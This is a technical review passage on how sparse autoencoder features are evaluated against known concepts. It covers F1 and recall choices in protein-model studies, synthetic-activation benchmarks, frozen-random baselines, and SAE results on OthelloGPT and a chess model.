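Simon and Zou (2024) encountered this problem in *InterPLM* when they compared SAE features from ESM-2, a language model of protein sequences, with annotations from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature fires on two positions in the domains of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 such proteins in the test set, it had perfect precision but a recall of 0.011, because it missed all the other amino acids in each domain. Its F1 score would be about 0.02, even though it found every domain.

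Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision per amino acid but recall per domain:

recall = domains with at least one correct detection / all domains

The recombinase feature then has a recall of 1.0 and a perfect F1 score. These scores are reasonable if the question is whether a feature recognizes a kind of domain. But the feature doesn't show where the domain begins or ends, and it gets the same score as one that marks the entire domain.

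Per-domain recall also makes it easier for a feature to score well by chance. A feature that fires at random on 2% of amino acids will hit a domain of 180 amino acids at least once 97% of the time. If the label covers half of all amino acids, the feature's precision is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.66, compared with 0.04 under ordinary recall. If the label covers 1% of amino acids, low precision keeps the F1 score near 0.02. High recall on long domains is therefore weak evidence that a feature matches the label, and a high F1 score is convincing only if precision is well above the label's overall frequency.

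Other protein studies calculate F1 differently. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses ordinary recall and a different set of thresholds, so its F1 scores are not directly comparable with those of Simon and Zou.

### Comparing directions

With synthetic activations, researchers can compare the true direction of each concept with the directions in the SAE's dictionary. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a true direction g, Korznikov and colleagues take the closest feature direction d:

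recovery(g) = max over features of (g · d) / (‖g‖ × ‖d‖)

They set the threshold for a match at a similarity of 0.8. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it matches neither.

With this rule, one feature can be the closest match for several concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by pairing features and concepts one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and reporting the average. They also check for duplicates by finding the closest concept to each feature, then dividing the number of different concepts found by the number of features.

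An SAE can have the right directions but activate them at the wrong times. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes a control that shuffles the directions among the features. The dictionary still contains the same directions, so its cosine score can't change, but each feature now adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Synthetic tests therefore also need an F1 score that measures whether features fire when their concepts are present.

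The true directions in trained networks are unknown, and a probe's direction is an unreliable substitute for them. Suppose a network stores two concepts along (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). A perfect probe for the first concept, which reads it without interference from the second, points along (0.87, 0.5). This is perpendicular to the second concept and 30 degrees from the first. An SAE feature with exactly the right direction would therefore have a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the probe.

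### Choices that change the score

Thresholds vary between studies. Klotz and colleagues count any strength above zero, while Simon and Zou try five thresholds up to 0.8 of the maximum. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, use 0.6 for features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The threshold can change which concept a feature seems to detect. Of 17 features they examined closely, seven fired strongly on an amino acid in some contexts and weakly on many of its other occurrences. Raising the threshold can make such a feature look specific to a context rather than like a general detector for the amino acid.

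Picking the best of thousands of features also raises scores, especially for rare variables. Suppose a variable is true on 5 of 1,000 inputs, and each of 10,000 features fires on 5 inputs at random. The average F1 score is 0.005, but there is about an 86% chance that at least one feature fires on two of the variable's five inputs and scores 0.4. If the variable were true on 100 inputs and each feature fired on 100 at random, the best score would be only about 0.2.

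The simplest protection against lucky matches is to choose the feature on one set of data and score it on another. Simon and Zou use 25,000 proteins for each step. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses descriptions of clinical trials, choosing the best feature for each attribute on half the trials and scoring it on the rest. Karvonen and colleagues split the data this way for board reconstruction, but their definition of coverage doesn't include a split.

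Researchers can also measure how much of a score comes from selecting the best feature. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in another study of Boltz-1, *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*. They shift the labels along the protein so that they no longer line up with the activations, repeat the search for the best feature, and subtract the resulting score from the real one. Single features had sometimes seemed to beat supervised probes on rare concepts, but most of this advantage disappeared after the subtraction.

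Statistical tests need a similar correction. *VFUSE* (2026) corrects for testing 12,288 features, and *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) corrects for testing 10,240. These corrections limit the share of false discoveries among the reported features, but with enough data even a weak association can still be statistically significant.

A larger dictionary may score higher partly because it has more features that could match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

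For rare labels, even a score on new data can depend on a few cases. Simon and Zou keep only concepts with more than 10 domains or 1,500 amino acids in the data used for selection. Missing labels can also lower a score. Jedryszek and colleagues tested probes for helices, stretches where the protein chain coils. The F1 score was 0.85 with labels computed for every amino acid, but 0.41 with Swiss-Prot labels, which cover only some amino acids. About 90% of the apparent false alarms under the Swiss-Prot labels were helices according to the fuller labels.

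The choice of concepts can matter more than any of these. Karvonen and colleagues exclude chess pieces on their starting squares because a token's position in the text reveals how far the game has progressed, and most pieces haven't moved early in a game. Under this rule, an SAE trained on the chess model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. Including pieces on their starting squares raised the score to 0.52.

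### Controls

A score can be high or low for reasons other than the quality of the SAE. Each of the main controls tests a different one.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random weights | The score comes from the input and the search for a match, not from what the network learned. |
| Input-only baseline | Simple facts about the input are enough to produce the score. |
| Raw neurons | The network's own neurons match the concepts just as well as the SAE's features. |
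| Supervised probe | The score is low because the variable is not linearly readable from the activations. |

For the random-weights control, researchers train a new SAE on a network with random or shuffled weights and score it the same way. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, coverage for "the player is in check" was 1.00 with trained weights and 0.13 with random ones. For "the player still has a queen", it was 0.96 and 0.93, so the high score is little evidence of anything the network learned. For "the player could give check on the next move", it was 0.54 and 0.52. A feature that is always active would score 0.52 for any variable that is true in 35% of positions.

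The random-weights control doesn't rule out every shortcut, because a trained network may have learned to extract a simple clue, such as the move number, that is hard to read from a random network. An input-only baseline, which gives the floor described in the previous section, tests for such clues directly.

Jedryszek and Crook used an input-only baseline to check an automated test of whether features are interpretable. They showed a language model four protein fragments on which a feature fired and one on which it didn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. The model succeeded in 34.3% of trials, compared with 20% for random guessing. A simple rule that used only the highlighted amino acids succeeded in 36.3%. Success on the test was therefore little evidence that the features captured anything more complex than amino acid identity.

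Comparing an SAE with raw neurons shows whether it improves on the units the network already has, but there are usually fewer neurons than SAE features. ESM-2 has 320 neurons per layer, while Simon and Zou's SAEs have 10,240 features. At most 46 neurons (14%) and 2,548 features (25%) in a layer matched an annotation, so the 55-fold difference in number is much smaller as a share. A dictionary of random directions can be as large as the SAE's. In *SAE-Audit*, the SAE's average F1 score was 0.40, which was 0.18 higher than for random directions and 0.26 higher than for neurons. Korznikov and colleagues use a stricter baseline of SAEs trained with some parts frozen at random values.

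A supervised probe helps explain a low score. For forks in chess, where one piece attacks two others at once, the SAE's coverage was 0.38, but the linear probe also reached only 0.68, so the SAE doesn't account for the whole gap between 0.38 and a perfect score.

Researchers can also train a probe on all the SAE's features together, which shows whether the SAE lost the information or spread it across several features. Jedryszek and colleagues found that the best single feature for helices in Boltz-1 had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the original activations. Across the concepts they tested in that part of the model, probes on all the features reached about 97% of the F1 score of probes on the original activations, so the SAE kept most of the linearly readable information even where no single feature captured it.

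## Tests on synthetic activations

Synthetic activations give the cleanest test of whether an SAE finds the right directions. The researcher draws a set of directions to serve as the true concepts, decides which are present in each example and how strongly, and adds them up. The SAE trains only on these sums, and the researcher then compares its dictionary with the original directions. If the SAE misses a concept, the reason can't be that the network never represented it or that the list of concepts was incomplete.

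*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) used twice as many concepts as dimensions. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more features per dimension, so Korznikov and colleagues made the test harder by using 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions.

### Recovery with the right size and sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions at random and let each concept appear independently of the others, with about 20 present at once. They gave every SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features, so both settings matched the true values. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery.

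In the first version, every concept was equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts, so the data contained enough information to identify the directions. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active features on every input, which reduces the number of alternative solutions that training can reach.

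In the second version, some concepts appeared in about 1 of 16 examples and others in 1 of 316,000. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three each recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

This bias follows from the loss, because failing to learn a concept adds to the reconstruction error only when that concept is present. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE could miss the other 57% with almost no effect on its average error. This seriously limits its use for discovery, since researchers are more likely to know the common concepts already.

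In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 768-dimensional activations with about 60 concepts present at once. They varied the number of concepts and how unequal their frequencies were, and recovery fell as either increased. The table shows results for equally common concepts, measured by the average cosine similarity between true directions and features, paired one to one.

| Number of concepts | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
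|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The lowest score is close to chance, because the nearest of 12,288 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. TopK did worse here than the original ReLU design, although it clearly performed best in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

Choi and colleagues also tested their own method, ConSDL, which has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the sparse set of feature strengths that best reconstructs the activation from the current dictionary. To undo shrinkage, it recalculates those strengths without the sparsity penalty before updating the dictionary. It also penalizes features that are active together and point in similar directions. ConSDL recovered nearly all the directions in all 16 combinations of size and frequency, so a lack of information in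 the data can't explain the SAEs' failures there.

### Why good reconstruction can coexist with wrong directions

When there are many more directions than dimensions, very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Suppose we replace the true concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' data with 3,200 random directions. The direction closest to a given activation will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so account for about 12% of its squared length. If each further pick accounted for 12% of the remainder, 20 picks would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, unexplained. Later picks do somewhat worse, and an SAE's encoder selects its features in one step instead of searching for them. Even so, the calculation shows that explaining 70% of the variance doesn't require a single correct direction.

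An SAE can also learn the right directions but reconstruct activations poorly. Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE for 3,072 concepts had nearly perfect directions but explained only 66% of the variance, about the same as the BatchTopK SAE that found 3 of 3,200 concepts. When they kept the ReLU SAE's dictionary fixed and searched for better strengths, explained variance rose to 89%, so most of the original error came from the encoder.

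Training can also produce a dictionary that neither matches the true concepts nor minimizes the loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on nested concepts, which systematically occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full dictionary. The typical similarity between a true concept and its closest feature was 0.5 to 0.7, and the SAEs used roughly ten times as many features per input as there were concepts present. According to theory for the two-concept case, merging nested concepts into one feature gives the lowest loss, but none of the 200 SAEs merged them either.

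### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whose true directions are unknown. They compared ordinary SAEs with three variants whose training they had restricted. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. The second kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The third was the "soft-frozen" SAE described earlier, whose directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees.

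If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's concepts, ordinary SAEs should clearly beat these variants. On automated descriptions, the best frozen variant scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which uses the single most relevant feature to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Causal editing transfers feature strengths from one word to another to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while preserving others, such as the language spoken there. On that test, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

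These headline figures take the best frozen variant for each test. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No variant matches the ordinary SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes close on sparse probing, but the researchers sampled its directions to follow the covariance of real activations, so they are not purely random. Only the soft-frozen SAE matches the ordinary SAE on causal editing, and it is the least restricted variant. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction free to turn by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen concept, compared with about 0.02 by chance.

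Across both models, with three training runs per SAE, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though often by a small margin. Chanin tested the same SAE repeatedly to measure how much such scores vary, and found that on the same layer of Gemma, two single sparse-probing scores had to differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different, more than the headline gap of 0.03.

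In some settings, the causal editing test barely separates good SAEs from useless ones. On Llama, one frozen JumpReLU SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, but it scored 0.49 on causal editing, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary SAE. This is probably because the score averages two parts, changing the target fact and preserving the others. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5.

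These experiments show that a high score on the usual tests doesn't establish that an SAE has found a model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests, and they don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. The scores are high partly because, in a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will correlate with sentiment or a programming language by chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* also reports that SAEs often get similar description scores whether the language model they were trained on has random or trained weights. The margin over a frozen or random baseline is therefore more informative than the score itself.

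### Correlated and hierarchical concepts

Concepts in real text depend on one another. For example, a passage about a golden retriever is also about a dog and an animal. SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, includes this kind of structure. Of its 16,384 concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a concept can appear only when its parent does and siblings never appear together. The benchmark also adds weak random correlations and makes some concepts much more common than others. About 34 concepts are present at once.

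Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 features because they expect language models to contain more concepts than any SAE has features. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because its concepts are linear by construction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88, and the most accurate directions, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar results, in the middle of the range. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When they reduced the number of dimensions so that concepts overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the concepts less well. They conclude that it was using the overlap to improve reconstruction.

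Supervised linear probes reached an F1 score of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the information was readable but the SAEs failed to isolate it. However, the small dictionary limits how accurate the directions can be. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 features on the true strengths and got an average similarity of about 0.87. That is a more realistic ceiling for the Matryoshka SAE's 0.78 than a perfect score of 1.

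In the main experiment, Chanin had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 search for better designs, with occasional guidance. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes, and the average similarity to 0.84. One change had the encoder select features, measure what the reconstruction missed, and correct the selection. With more than three rounds of correction, the reconstruction explained more variance, but the features matched the concepts less well.

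Claude's result shows that the original gap was not a fixed limit of SAEs, but it's not yet clear that the new design is better for language models. Chanin suspects that part of the gain is specific to this benchmark. On language models, the correction step seemed to fail at the strength that worked best on synthetic data, and the other tests were too noisy to be conclusive.

The ranking of the original designs is also uncertain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last, with average similarities of 0.83 and 0.38 for 100 active features. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different training settings and similarity measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK. But the opposite results for Matryoshka are a reason not to choose a design based on one synthetic ranking.

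### The wrong sparsity setting

With real activations, nobody knows how many concepts are present at once, so researchers have to guess how many features should be active. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a wrong guess can produce wrong features even when the concepts don't overlap.

Their smallest example has five concepts whose directions are at right angles, with two concepts present on average. The first tends to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five directions exactly. When the researchers lowered the SAE's average to 1.8 active features and started training from the correct solution, it moved away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each came to include some of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present,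 their features included a negative amount of its direction.

Mixing features in this way improves reconstruction. Suppose concepts A and B are at right angles, each has strength 1 when present, and only one feature may be active. When both are present, a feature for A alone leaves a squared error of 1, while a feature halfway between them leaves none. When only A is present, the feature for A leaves no error and the halfway feature leaves 0.5. The halfway feature therefore has the lower average error if B is present in more than a third of the cases that include A.

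The effect was large in an experiment with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With five active features, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. The limit of five affected every feature. Allowing 18 active features also produced some mixed features, but many stayed correct.

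This may explain some failures on language models, but it can't explain those in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where the sparsity was correct and the concepts were independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right sparsity from how strongly activations line up with the directions of features that should be inactive, because mixed features line up with more inputs. In the 50-concept experiment, this measure was lowest at the true value of 11. In several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it gave an estimate of roughly 200 active features. Sparse probing also worked best at that level, whereas many public SAEs use fewer than 100.

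### Simulated gene activity

In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) simulated gene activity in cells instead of constructing activations directly. The simulation starts with hidden variables that represent core biological programs. Differences between experimental batches and between cell types modify these variables, which then determine the measured activity of each gene. Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the measurements, then trained SAEs on the autoencoder's internal representation.

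The SAE features almost perfectly matched the measurements and the variables one step before them, but no individual feature directly represented the original core programs. The SAE may not be the cause, because even a linear regression on the network's representation recovered those programs less well than any other variables.

SAEs also did not identify the hidden variables significantly better than older methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. But they recovered some of the simulation's structure. When Schuster compared each feature with the genes it resembled, 75% to 95% of the links between hidden variables and genes were correct, depending on the threshold. These results suggest that SAE features in real biological models may describe the measurements more directly than the processes that produced them.

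### The assumption of linear, sparse concepts

Apart from Schuster's simulation, these tests build in the linear, sparse structure that SAEs need, so failures are stronger evidence than successes. But synthetic data can also be unrealistically hard. Korznikov and colleagues argue that because their concepts are independent, more realistic data would only make recovery harder. This overlooks how crowded their space is. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a concept's closest neighbor typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.37, ignoring sign. The figure in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a billion concepts would produce in a model about the size of Gemma-2-2B. Adding correlations to Korznikov and colleagues' data would make the test harder, but reducing the overlap could make it easier. Crowding doesn't fully explain the failures, since TopK succeeded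 in their data and failed in some of Choi and colleagues' less crowded settings.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models. Matryoshka SAEs do better at isolating concepts than at reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite, and supervised probes beat both. This is some evidence that the benchmark resembles real activations, although different causes could produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Choi and colleagues' results show that recovery can depend heavily on such details.

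Choi and colleagues also trained the same SAE several times from different random starting points and compared the dictionaries, a check that doesn't require knowing the true directions. Across their synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Poor agreement on a real model therefore suggests that the SAE has missed them. Good agreement is weaker evidence of success, because every run can learn the same wrong directions when the loss favors mixed features.

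## Tests on Othello and chess models

Unlike synthetic activations, Othello and chess models can show how SAEs perform on concepts that a network has learned for itself, because earlier work with probes and edits had shown that these models represent the board square by square. The first results seemed to contradict each other, with SAEs recovering about 5%, 52% or 95% of the Othello board depending on how recovery was scored.

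### An early test on OthelloGPT

In early 2024, Robert Huben trained an SAE on a new copy of OthelloGPT to see whether it would find the same 192 variables as linear probes, one for each combination of square and state. Huben counted a variable as found if a single direction detected it with an AUROC above 0.9. The probes met this standard for 180 variables. The other 12 belong to the four central squares, which are never empty.

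Huben trained the SAE on activations from layer 6. It had 1,024 features, twice the number of dimensions. About 122 features were active in each position, and together they explained 83% of the variance. Only nine of the 180 (5%) met the standard, and all nine detected empty squares. The best feature for telling who owned a disc was for a corner and had an AUROC of 0.86.

Empty squares and corners are the easy cases because the model doesn't need to keep track of flips. A square is empty until a player moves there, and a disc in a corner can never flip. A square is also more likely to be empty early in the game. If players are equally likely to fill a square at any point, a feature that tracked only the move number would detect whether it is empty with an AUROC of about 0.8. The nine features did better than that, but the standard of 0.9 is not far above it.

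Huben trained the SAE ten times from different random starting points, and each time the successful features were concentrated on the corners and the squares around the center.

However, the experiment had several weaknesses. Huben's copy of OthelloGPT was trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million and made illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original. The probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with less than 1% in earlier work. The SAE was trained on only about 21 million activations, counting repeats, and another researcher suggested using 10 to 100 times as much data. It also used the same weights in its encoder and decoder. When Huben trained SAEs with separate weights on earlier layers, the best result rose to 33 of 180. These SAEs still found almost nothing in the ring of squares between the edge and the squares around the center.

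The weak model is probably not the main explanation. Another team trained SAEs with various sizes and sparsity penalties on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT and reported very similar results, although it didn't publish figures.

The number of variables an SAE found depended partly on how it enforced sparsity. Another researcher reused Huben's code and model to compare several methods on layer 3. An SAE with the ordinary L1 penalty found 29 variables, while an SAE with no sparsity penalty found only 1. The best method, which kept the 70 largest strengths and reduced the others to small values instead of zero, found 45. The ranking is tentative because the researcher chose the settings partly by guesswork. Even the best method found only a quarter of the variables that the probes could find.

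### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, using the original OthelloGPT and one of Karvonen's chess models. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 features and was trained on 300 million tokens. They took activations after the sixth layer, just before white's move, so "mine" always meant white.

They scored the SAEs on coverage, which uses the best single feature for each variable, and on board reconstruction, which combines all high-precision features. The table shows the best scores for piece positions.

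| Score | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, random-weights model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The random-weights control could barely reconstruct either board, so the high reconstruction scores reflect something the models learned. The SAEs scored lower than the probes, which shows that they missed some information, especially in chess. The size of the chess gap is uncertain because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives lower scores for the SAEs (0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction) and doesn't explain the difference.

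The 2024 Othello coverage score is probably too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code excludes empty squares but still divides by all 192 variables instead of the remaining 128, so the score can't exceed 0.667. They don't explicitly say that this affects the 2024 score, but they left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with it.

The random-weights control also fits this explanation. On average over a game, each player owns about 27% of the squares. A feature that always fires would therefore have an F1 score of about 0.42 for a typical square, and two-thirds of that is 0.28, close to the control's published coverage of 0.27. Without the error, coverage would be 0.78 instead of 0.52 for the SAE and about 0.41 instead of 0.27 for the control.

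Karvonen and colleagues also tested chess properties that can depend on several pieces or on the game's history. For each property, the table compares the F1 score of a linear probe with the coverage of the best SAE.

| Property | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, random-weights model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player can capture the opponent's queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
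| The player still has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| The opponent threatens a given square | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The player can legally move to a given square | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| A piece is pinned to the king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAE's clearest success is en passant, a pawn capture available only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares. A single feature detected it almost as well as the probe did, and the random-weights control failed completely. For the two bishops, the SAE scored 0.86, barely above the control. Both the SAE and the probe scored low on pins, so the model may not represent pins linearly.

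### The sparsity penalty and dictionary size

Karvonen and colleagues also introduced a new training method called p-annealing, which changes the sparsity penalty during training. It replaces the L1 penalty with

λ(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + z₃ᵖ + …)

where p starts at 1, which gives the ordinary L1 penalty, and gradually falls to 0.2. With p = 1, one feature with strength 4 costs the same as four features with strength 1. With p = 0.2, the single feature costs about 1.3 and the four features still cost 4. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active features, and it puts less pressure on strong features to shrink.

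Training is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution if it starts with a low p, so the researchers begin with the easier L1 problem. As p falls, they adjust λ so that the overall strength of the penalty doesn't suddenly change.

SAEs trained this way did better than ordinary ones on both the usual scores and coverage. Their coverage was similar to that of Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation to process each activation. In some cases the Gated SAEs had a higher loss recovered without better coverage, so loss recovered alone would have been a misleading way to choose between the two methods.

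P-annealing reduces shrinkage but doesn't remove the incentive to merge concepts. Suppose two concepts at right angles are both present with strength 1. Two separate features have a total sparsity penalty of 2 whatever the value of p. A single feature halfway between them needs a strength of 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41 when p = 1 but only 1.07 when p = 0.2. The penalty for merging therefore falls relative to the penalty for separate features as p falls.

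SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on sparsity and loss recovered, but those with 8,192 did better on the new scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Some of the gain in coverage could come from chance matches, but this is less likely for reconstruction, which the researchers scored on separate games.

### Why the results range from 5% to 95%

Huben used different models, SAEs and lists of variables from Karvonen and colleagues, so their results are not directly comparable. Better models, more training and larger dictionaries may explain part of the improvement. Karvonen and colleagues also left out empty squares, the only variables that Huben's first SAE found, so that SAE would have found none of the 120 variables on their list.

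They can't explain why the same group of SAEs has scores of 52% and 95%. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to the many features for configurations of several squares.

For example, suppose a player owns the disc on d3 in 300 of 1,000 positions. Ten features each fire on 60 of those positions, and each responds to a different arrangement of d3 and its neighbors. Together they cover 285 of the 300 positions, and none fires when the player doesn't own d3. This one set of features gets very different scores:

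- **AUROC:** Each feature scores only 0.60, so by Huben's standard the SAE has not found the variable.
- **Coverage:** The best single feature has perfect precision but a recall of 0.20, so its F1 score is 0.33.
- **Reconstruction:** The ten features together have an F1 score of 0.97.

Huben found a feature that fired most strongly when white owned all five squares from f2 to f6, and more weakly when white owned the five squares from e2 to e6. A researcher who trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT found that single-square features were more common in the middle layers, while later layers had more features for combinations of neighboring squares.

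In Othello, the L1 penalty favors SAE features for such combinations. Every move turns at least one line of discs the same color, so long runs of one color are common. If five discs have directions at right angles, each with strength 1, five separate features have a total L1 penalty of 5, while a single feature for the whole run has a penalty of only √5, or about 2.24. There are far too many possible arrangements for each to have its own feature, but learning the common ones can greatly reduce the penalty.

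The board also poorly fits the assumption that few concepts are present at once. Exactly 64 of the 192 Othello variables are true in every position. Even if empty squares are ignored, an average position has about 34 discs to describe. Training an SAE to use few features therefore strongly favors features that each describe several squares.

### Failure or a different vocabulary

Researchers disagreed about whether Huben's result showed a failure of SAEs. One critic wrote that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning that researchers can't decide in advance which concepts a model should use. A probe may read each square separately even if the model computes with units other than single squares. The critic argued that without a good account of how OthelloGPT chooses its moves, we can't know which features an SAE should find.

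The same critic also suggested that the L1 penalty could make an SAE learn "A and B" and "A without B" even if the model represents A on its own. This is a different argument, because it would mean the SAE had misrepresented the model. It also implies that small combinations of features should classify the board well, a prediction that the reconstruction scores of Karvonen and colleagues later supported.

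Huben agreed that researchers don't get to choose the model's concepts, but thought this was partly why the result was worrying. A model might contain some concepts that people understand and others that they don't. An SAE could then produce many interpretable features and still miss the familiar concepts. Huben worried that the same thing could happen when researchers try to interpret a much more capable system. One example is enough to show that finding interpretable features doesn't guarantee finding the ones researchers need.

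There is good evidence that OthelloGPT represents the state of each square separately. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for one square, the model's predictions changed as if that disc had flipped. An SAE without a feature for a square's state therefore leaves out something that can control the model's behavior, even if its other features describe the board accurately.

But there is also evidence that the model uses configurations. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied the model's neurons without an SAE. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped, with at most four questions per prediction.

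These short trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Many of the rules described patterns that make a move legal. For example, a neuron might fire when a square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own disc.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones associated with one pattern. They compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore seem to do roughly what the rules describe, but the model usually has other ways to predict the move.

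These neurons contribute to the activations on which Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs. Some configuration features may therefore reflect real computations in the model, while others may exist only because they reduce the penalty. Matching features to squares can't distinguish the two.

The distinction matters less if the only goal is to recover the board, but the 95% score is an optimistic measure of how well the method would discover unknown structure. To reconstruct the board, researchers first use the correct labels to work out which squares each feature reliably indicates. Someone who didn't already know the rules of Othello would have to infer from thousands of features for overlapping arrangements that the board has 64 squares.

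An unfamiliar vocabulary can also make a correct feature look odd. Karvonen and colleagues found a chess feature that fired for a knight on e2 or e7. These squares are mirror images from the two players' points of view. They suggest that the feature may detect an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank.

### How features change with depth

He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller Othello model, with six layers and 128 dimensions, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained SAEs on what each part of a layer adds, rather than on the full activations between layers. Features in the first layer mostly identified the latest move. Features in the middle layers indicated who owned discs, and features in the last layer identified empty squares and legal moves.

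He et al. report that their SAEs found every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes. This is a much weaker result than finding every variable, because one feature for one square is enough to show that a type exists. It is compatible with both Huben's 5% and the higher scores of Karvonen et al.

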